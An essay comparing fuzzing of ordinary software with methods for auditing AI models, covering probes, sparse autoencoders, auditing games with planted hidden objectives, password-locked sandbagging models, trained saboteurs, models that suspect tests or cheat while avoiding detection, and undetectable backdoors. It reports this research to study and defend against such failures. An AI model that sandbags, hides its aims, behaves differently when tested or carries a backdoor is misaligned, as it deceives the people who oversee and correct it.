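| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL's display shows the number of paths found and the time since the last new one, but no estimate of what remains to be found. After 24 hours, AFL had found its last new path 31 seconds earlier. This might have persuaded a user to continue, although new paths had become ten times rarer.

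A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so *U* is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using the Good-Turing estimate this way when a fuzzer has found no errors. If the inputs were independent, the 3/*N* bound is tighter, giving 0.02 in a million after 124.8 million clean inputs. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to stop, because it indicates whether the fuzzer is still finding new paths.

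Both figures cover only inputs that this fuzzer can produce from these seeds, and only errors that its sanitizer can detect. Böhme himself states the restriction to the fuzzer's own search space. The faulty permission check in the invented parser would not affect the estimate.

### The bias of a fuzzer that learns

The derivation assumes that the probabilities stay the same, as they do for a fuzzer that never changes its seeds. AFL saves interesting inputs and mutates them, so its probabilities keep changing. For example, a fuzzer that changes one letter at a time might test the earlier program that crashes on the word "bad!". While its best input has no correct letters, the next input has no chance of causing the crash. Once it has saved an input with three correct letters, the chance is 1 in 1,024. An estimate based on the early inputs would have far understated the risk of a later crash.

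Böhme's own data include a similar surprise. After ten minutes, AFL had covered 70.5% of the decoder's statements, and the method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes. It reached 83.3% because AFL had found a way into new code. Most of the other predictions were within one percentage point. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates also improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs. Böhme concluded that the estimators work reasonably well for AFL despite the bias.

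A later study, cited by Shirai and colleagues, found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in coverage-guided fuzzing and proposed a more realistic estimate.

Estimates of the total number of paths can also be too high. Böhme estimates the number of undiscovered paths by squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gave 447² / 140, or about 1,430 more, for a total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was 18% too high.

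Testers estimate the maximum amount of code a fuzzer can reach, and use that figure to set budgets and decide when to stop. These estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true maximum for a large program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to assess how reliable they are. Even a reliable estimate of coverage would not show how many bugs remain.

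A falling rate of new bugs doesn't settle that question either. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) notes that if a program has finitely many bugs, the average number of new ones found per mutation must fall to zero in the long run. Each bug can be new only once, so the average would also fall to zero for a poor fuzzer that could reach only half of the bugs. The paper instead measures how often a fuzzer triggers bugs, including ones it has already found. This helps compare fuzzers but doesn't estimate the remaining risk.

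### The cost of the next bug

Fuzzing for longer or on more machines always reduces the remaining risk a little. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, measured how quickly the benefit shrinks, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, but each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed by the same factor.

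Suppose one input in a million triggers one bug in a program, one in 10 million triggers another, one in 100 million triggers a third, and so on. Each bug takes ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. A fuzzer that runs ten times as fast finds all the old bugs ten times faster but adds only about one new bug.

The measurements fit this pattern well. With 512 machines instead of one, libFuzzer would have needed less than a minute to find as many crashes as one machine found in almost six hours. But new discoveries grew by only a roughly constant amount each time the number of machines doubled. For three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with AFL, the number of saved inputs grew even more slowly. The XML library libxml2 was an exception, because its coverage suddenly started to grow faster after a long run and then settled into a new steady pattern.

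Böhme and Falk estimated how their fuzzers would perform on hundreds of machines by taking runs on one machine and dividing the times, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real fuzzing would need more computing than they estimated.

The result is fairly encouraging for defenders who fuzz heavily. In Böhme and Falk's example, Google fuzzes on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing, then uses 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. But if Google leaves the five bugs unfixed, the attacker can find them with only as many machines as Google used.

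The attacker may not use the same fuzzer, though. Changing the seed, harness or oracle changes how likely a fuzzer is to find each bug, and an attacker who reads the code isn't sampling inputs. Mozilla could have run its certificate decoder's harness on 250 million machines without finding the NSS signature flaw, because that harness never verified a signature.

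## Does looking inside an AI model find flaws that testing its behaviour misses?

A language model's source code is short and reveals little about how the model will behave, because the behaviour depends mostly on the model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. The model uses the weights and the text it receives to calculate further numbers, called activations, layer by layer, until it has a probability for every possible next word. No programmer chose the weights, so an auditor can't read them like the code of a parser.

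People look for flaws in AI models mainly by behavioural red-teaming, which means giving a model inputs that might bring out bad behaviour and judging its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out from the weights and activations how the model computes those outputs. Some methods fall in between because they use activations without explaining them, much as the fuzzer AFL uses its edge counters.

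| What the tester uses | With a program | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Black-box fuzzing | Behavioural red-teaming |
| Internal signals, without interpreting them | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Neuron coverage, probes |
| An explanation of the mechanism | Manual audit | Mechanistic interpretability |

A tester may also be able to search the model's training data and explain a flaw without looking inside the model. Some of the successes of interpretability depend on such a search.

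### Neuron coverage

The first attempts to use internal signals copied fuzzing. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) replaced it with neuron coverage. A neuron is a unit that calculates one activation, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold. For example, if the only test input pushes four of a network's six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

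DeepXplore also used differential testing. It changed an input to several networks trained for the same task until their predictions differed, while trying to activate new neurons. A network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so DeepXplore could calculate which small changes would help most, whereas AFL has to find useful changes by trial and error. A standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. This looked like the kind of gap that coverage-guided fuzzing closes in ordinary programs.

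*TensorFuzz* (2018) applied the rest of the fuzzing loop to neural networks and measured coverage on their activations. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), TensorFuzz found numerical errors and inputs on which a network disagreed with a compressed copy of itself. Flaws like these are easy to check for automatically, because a computer can recognise an invalid number or a disagreement.

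*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) soon questioned the coverage measure. It argued from preliminary experiments that the reported successes probably came from deliberately searching for inputs that fool the network, not from high coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took two standard methods for finding small changes to an image that make a network misjudge it, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They then generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and checked whether the sets with higher coverage fooled the networks more often.

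Harel-Canada and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and success in only 2 of their 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. They warn against using coverage as the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. Their experiment counted only one kind of defect, so coverage might still help with others.

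One likely reason for the failure is that crossing a neuron's threshold is a much weaker sign of new behaviour than taking a new branch in a program. A programmer writes a branch to distinguish two cases, so an input that takes a new branch usually makes the program do something new. Nobody designed the neuron to distinguish two cases, and it may respond to many unrelated things.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study by Yan and others in which retraining networks on coverage-guided tests raised coverage without a matching improvement in quality. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still used such coverage measures, and *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposed another fuzzer for neural networks.

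### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a much more successful way of using internal signals. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold *t*:

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ > *t*

Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. They don't need to know what any single activation means.

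Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to work out what a model's activations mean. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary as it is trained to rebuild the original activations from those few features. Researchers then label each feature, for example as "criticism of government", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

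In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods detect requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of disguise that had not appeared in training. They expected the autoencoder to do better on these unfamiliar requests, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training examples.

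The opposite happened. The ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. Detectors based on a single autoencoder feature did worse, and those based on five or more were almost perfect on familiar requests but less reliable on unfamiliar ones. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether they ended with a bracket, that a probe could have used to tell them apart. But Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found this without it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly found that autoencoders sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,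 Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test what autoencoders are for, since even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into meaningful parts might not produce a better detector. He also argued that a probe used only as a detector shouldn't count as interpretability, so its success should lower expectations for interpretability in general on such tasks, not only for autoencoders. Another commenter pointed out that a probe trained on clean examples of a concept is close to the best possible detector for it.

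One of the DeepMind researchers replied that this was one of several failures behind their change of priorities, and that a good autoencoder should at least have come close. Both sides still thought autoencoders could be useful for suggesting hypotheses. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. For example, a model that reports what it takes to be true and one that reports what its user believes will give the same answers whenever the user is right. Another participant doubted this would be a problem in practice if people put as much effort into collecting examples as into interpretability.

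Marks's objection limits what the comparison can show. The comparison tested detectors for a flaw that the researchers had already defined and could illustrate with thousands of examples. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no such examples.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The right answer is known, as it is when bugs are planted in a program, but the planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

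In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it had learned would score well with the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this aim. The hidden aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Because only one team was limited in this way, its failure could be bad luck. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

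Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative to interpretability in this game. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with a language model as the auditor in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The auditor found the hidden aim in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs. Interpretability tools and the search of training data were both key to its success. The researchers had used this game while developing the auditor, so it may do worse elsewhere.

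Auditors have a harder task when a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. They gave three other models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditing team had 160 hours of work to question the models and apply probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from random guessing, and wrongly concluded that all three harmless models were hiding abilities.

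The probes provided information that questioning had not. They pointed to one of the underperforming models on many tests, but the harmless quirks also triggered them. In another 80 hours, the team could retrain the models, and a single correct example fully restored the performance of both underperforming ones. Retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. It was the best detection method in the game, and it requires access to the weights but no explanation of them.

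After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and a kind of fuzzing that adds random noise inside the model. Both showed some promise, but there was no strong evidence that either would have let the auditors win.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of different tools more carefully. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on invented documents describing it. They then trained the copies not to admit to the behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. The combinations gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

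The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They had another model write many varied prompts in unusual formats, such as a text for the target to continue instead of a question to answer. The tools rely only on the target's outputs, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary user has.

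Tools that use the model's internals helped less, and mainly on the easiest targets:

| Models taught through documents, with weaker concealment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 40.2% |
| Conversation and an internal tool (average of five) | 46.9% |
| Conversation and the best black-box tool | 86.6% |

On models that were better at concealing their faults, internal tools reduced the auditor's success rate by nearly four percentage points on average. The worst tool changes a model's activations to push it towards honest answers. It lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3% because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor followed these false leads.

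The black-box tools probably succeeded largely because of the training data. A model that has learned a behaviour from documents may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. In another case, the target had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When a tool made it write messages from imaginary users, many of these users claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the auditor to the hidden behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internal tools helped. When the models had learned from conversations and concealed their behaviour more strongly, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

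A sparse autoencoder sometimes revealed what conversation alone had missed. One group of models gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which highlighted features about regulation. But with two of the black-box tools, the auditor found it in 15 of 16 runs, so better behavioural testing would also have found this flaw.

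The auditor also failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might learn much more from the same tools, so AuditBench is better evidence about what automated auditors can currently do with interpretability than about what an expert could do.

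### Auditing by conversation

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates behavioural red-teaming. The user supplies short seed instructions describing situations to test. An auditing model turns each one into a long conversation with the target, and the tool scores the transcript for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Bloom, a related tool, generates tests for a behaviour the user specifies. Bricken and colleagues earlier built an agent for the same purpose, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

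As in fuzzing, the choice of seeds affects which flaws are found. In AuditBench, the auditor could read the results of Petri's standard seeds, many of which concern sabotage in high-stakes situations. With these results, it recognised a model's tendency to give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it used ordinary conversation. But it found an unusually strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using ordinary conversation. It had relied on Petri's results and questioned the target less itself.

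In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to study the results and classified all five correctly.

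The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had produced incriminating transcripts for the other two and usually scored them correctly, but this evidence did not show up in the averages or the summary because even the harmless models often behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Basili and Selby's testers also overlooked faults that were visible in their outputs.

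This success involved no interpretability, but the saboteurs did not try to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that subtler sabotage, or a model trained to hide its aims, would be harder to catch. Anthropic has also used Petri to measure whether AI agents could repair flaws in a model's training, but cautions in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that a good score on such tests is only an indirect sign of good behaviour in real use.

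### Turning activations into text

The best result so far for looking inside comes from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. They use two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, *V*, turns a list of activations *h* into a short text, and the other, *R*, tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training reduces the error

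‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important, *R* can't reconstruct it. The trained versions account for about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries and penalise *V* for drifting too far from normal language. The explanations still contain invented details. For example, if the model is processing a text about a dynasty, the explanation may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

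Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new version of the game with the chocolate recipes, in which the auditor had no access to the training data. The auditor found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of runs with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic says the earlier tools had succeeded by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. The new result is fairly direct evidence that internal information can reveal a flaw when the auditor can't find its source elsewhere. But the auditor failed in at least 85% of runs with the new tool, and the company that built the tool ran the test, on one artificial model.

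Anthropic also used the tool when auditing two of its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The behaviour was visible without looking inside the model, but the explanations helped researchers find its cause.

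Other findings concerned things the models had not said. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations referred to avoiding detection. They also suggested that both models suspected tests more often than they said they did. Both findings would have been hard to make with behavioural tests alone. But Anthropic's earlier assessment of its Claude 4 models drew on an agent that simply held hundreds of conversations at once. In trials, that agent had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review many transcripts.

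The new tool would require too much computation for a search on that scale. It writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each list of activations, and a model produces such a list for every piece of text it processes. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the tool on all of a long transcript, so someone first has to decide which parts to examine.

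## How far does the comparison between programs and AI models hold?

Auditing experiments have given mixed evidence on whether looking inside an AI model reveals more flaws than testing it. The record of finding flaws in ordinary software is much longer, and people could use it to argue for either method.

### From fuzzing to red-teaming

The argument for testing models from outside might go like this:

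1. In ordinary software, automated testing has found more flaws than people have found by understanding the code.
2. AI models are harder to understand than ordinary programs.
3. If testing beats understanding where understanding is fairly easy, it will also do so where understanding is harder.
4. Therefore, people who want to find flaws in AI models should rely more on behavioural red-teaming than on interpretability.

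None of the writers discussed here makes the whole argument. Thomas Dullien comes close to the first premise. In his abstract for FUZZING 2024, he also calls brute-force exploration an important component of all AI, but he doesn't discuss how to test AI models. Google came closer to the conclusion in 2021, while lobbying the European Union about its draft AI law. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. This claim supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, not its source code.

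*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems suit black-box audits because auditors can easily query them repeatedly. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when auditors need more access.

The first premise is probably true of the world's total number of bugs, but nobody has shown that it holds for equal effort on the same program. The third premise rests on the assumption that only understanding gets harder when we move from programs to models, but search may get harder too. The fuzzer AFL could build a JPEG image from the word "hello" because djpeg's programmers had written a separate check for each part of the format. A neural network has no such checks to guide a fuzzer, and neuron coverage turned out to be a poor replacement.

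### From audits to interpretability

The opposite argument also starts from the record of ordinary software:

1. Testing can miss a flaw that only rare inputs trigger, or that no oracle recognises.
2. People have found such flaws by reading code, and have ruled some out with proofs.
3. The most dangerous flaws in AI models are likely to be of this kind.
4. Researchers can learn to understand a model's weights well enough to do the same.
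5. Therefore, they should look inside models and not rely on testing alone.

Zerologon and CompCert are good evidence for the first two premises. Casper and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument, since they compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. They point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't study a separate filter on its own. However, Casper and colleagues don't base their case on what code audits have found.

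In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei supports the third premise. He worries about models that deceive people, and compares testing for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it is obviously unreliable.

Much of what Casper and colleagues want auditors to do with a model's weights requires access to them but not an understanding of how they work. For example, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. These methods resemble coverage-guided fuzzing more than a manual audit. The paper is therefore a better argument against testing models only from the outside than it is for interpretability. The most doubtful part of the argument is the separate claim that researchers can understand weights the way auditors understand code.

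### Listing every feature

The most ambitious proposal, often called enumerative safety, is to list everything a model represents and check the list. Anthropic researchers set out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Testing can show that a model deceived nobody in a million conversations, but a complete list of its features and how they affect each other might support a claim about every conversation. It might also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for.

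The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. Without it, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. A later paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that the space of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially, so researchers can't search it unless they split it into independent parts. For example, 100 independent features that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but researchers would need to understand only the 100 features.

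Even a complete list of a model's features would need careful interpretation. A model that knows about the world will probably have a feature for deception, because people deceive each other, so researchers would have to show something more specific, such as that this feature never affects certain parts of the model's computation. The Anthropic researchers also expected every approach to superposition to be very difficult in large language models.

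In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If Sonnet contained a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them, so a feature's absence from the 30 million would be very weak evidence that the model lacked it.

Amodei's goal is less demanding. He wants a checkup, like a medical scan, that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Such a scan would help find flaws but could not rule them out. In 2026, Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text was still far from this goal, since an auditor using it usually failed to find a planted aim.

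Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders after a simple probe outperformed them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, they argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could grasp might have to fit in about a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that an explanation this short would leave out unusual cases, which is often where the risks are. They also consider the record of interpretability research poor. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

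Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing each mechanism. They do not conclude that people should only test models from outside. Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering.

The objection about compression is strong against trying to rule out flaws by understanding a whole model, but weaker against trying to find individual flaws. Nobody could summarise Firefox in a paragraph either, but an auditor can find a buffer overflow in it by understanding a single copy operation.

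### Code that people wrote to be read

Firefox's developers designed it in modules, so people can study one part at a time and reason about whether the browser is correct. Mozilla therefore doubts that AI will find kinds of flaw that people can't comprehend, but warns that this could change if AI systems write more of the code and make it too complex for people to follow.

Training does nothing to make a model's weights readable. Amodei repeats a colleague's remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Developers choose the training conditions but don't design the resulting mechanisms.

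CompCert is an especially poor guide to what researchers could prove about a model, because its developers wrote the compiler and the proof together and chose code they could reason about. A trained model is more like an existing, tangled program that happens to pass its tests, which is much harder to prove correct.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

AI models have no equivalent of AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors in any C program, because whether a model's output is a flaw depends on context. The same sentence about a poisonous gas may be a safety warning in one conversation and part of a recipe in another, and people disagree about many less extreme cases.

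Testers therefore use substitutes. For dangerous chemicals, one measure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) was whether the answer contained a certain keyword, which a safety warning might contain too. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests defining a failure as whatever another language model judges to be one. The judge's mistakes then affect the result. If 10 out of a million answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, somebody has to find the 10 harmful answers among about 10,000 harmless ones.

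In ordinary software, human readers had their clearest advantage over fuzzers when a flaw had no readily available oracle to detect it. Interpretability doesn't automatically have this advantage. A researcher who works out how a model produces an answer still has to decide whether the answer is bad, and reading the answer may be the easiest way to do that.

### Repair by retraining

A developer can fix the invented parser's overflow by adding a length check, and can see from the code that the check stops every oversized message. A model has no faulty line to correct, so developers usually use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train the model on them. According to Wu and Hilton, training against one search method generally gives weak protection against inputs that another method finds.

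Retraining may also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, so developers can't assume that earlier test results still apply. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about ordinary bug fixes. But a programmer can often argue that a small change affects only one part of a program, which nobody can yet do for a change to millions of weights.

Retraining makes testing more useful for AI models than for programs. Miller's students had to work out why each program crashed, while an AI developer can train on a model's failures without knowing their cause. Understanding the cause may still lead to a better repair. For example, developers who trace a problem to faulty training data can correct that data, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

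### Models that recognise a test

A parser treats a test message exactly as it would the same message from a real user. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* similarly claims that the results of black-box audits of AI systems are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the tests match real use. A test may contain clues that it is a test, and the model may behave differently when those clues are missing.

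Ordinary software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only during them. More realistic tests on the road exposed the difference. Someone reading the software could also have found the instructions that recognised the test, because engineers had written them. A model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and nobody could find this behaviour by reading its source code.

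Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme case called deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only if it is. They don't offer evidence that this happens. Casper and colleagues describe a simpler danger, closer to Volkswagen's case, in which developers who know the tests can change how a model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

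There is some evidence that AI models recognise tests. Results from Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview suspected they were being tested more often than they said. If so, counting how often a model mentions being tested will underestimate how often it suspects a test, and looking inside the model has a real advantage over reading its output. But a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise. To find out, researchers would have to make the same situation look more or less like a test and compare the results.

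### Failures too rare to observe

The limits of sampling apply to models as much as to programs. By the 3/*N* rule, 3 million realistic queries without a failure suggest a failure rate below one in a million. But Jones and colleagues point out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, so even that rate could mean thousands of failures daily.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce many refusals and then a harmful answer. A single test without a failure is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a parser. However, a tester can measure how close a prompt comes to causing a failure, while a fuzzer got no such information about images that nearly overflowed libwebp's tables. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a certain kind of output its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate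 it by running the prompt many times or, for one specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and each prompt runs once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

For a million prompts that each have a one in a million chance of causing a failure, this is about 63%.

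A few prompts often account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They turn each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. For the riskiest prompts, they assume that

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The table gives an invented example that follows this formula exactly.

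| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one causes a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

Running each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably reveal nothing, but the trend warns of failures in a larger set.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. Like the 3/*N* rule, it gives little protection against an attacker who keeps adapting.

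Wu and Hilton compared searching for failures with extrapolating from a model's internals. They gave small language models random text and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next word. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

The best methods used importance sampling, in which testers choose inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then correct for that choice. Suppose a tester wants to estimate the chance that four random bytes spell "DELE", which is 1 in 2³². If the tester uses "DELE" in half of the tests, half of them succeed. To correct for this, each success counts as 2⁻³² ÷ ½ = 2⁻³¹ instead of 1. The average over all tests is then half of 2⁻³¹, or 2⁻³², the true probability. The method fails if the tester can't find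 inputs that cause the rare output.

The other methods did not search for such inputs. One of them recorded a model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and assumed the parts vary independently. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This gave better estimates than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

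Search therefore did better in this comparison, although it covered only single-word outputs from models with at most four layers. Wu and Hilton also describe a hypothetical model that calculates a cryptographic hash of its input. Search would have no realistic chance of finding an input that gives a chosen result, but researchers could still estimate the probability of that result by treating the hash as random.

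*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure differs from estimating how likely failures are. Its method estimates that likelihood by sampling in a trained language model's activation space.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing can detect some backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could build in a hidden check for a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. It could then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications, such as different final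 digits in the loan amount, that guarantee approval. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the model's decision differs from that of a model without the backdoor.

The same trick would work in an ordinary program. If a programmer made the invented parser delete every record when it receives a message with a valid secret signature, a fuzzer would have practically no chance of triggering the deletion, but an auditor could see it in the code. Someone who examined the bank's model might also find the signature check, because this proof covers only testers who see nothing but outputs.

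However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some simple kinds of model, nobody can efficiently tell whether a backdoor exists, even with the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. One defence they suggest is to verify the training process, including the source of those numbers.

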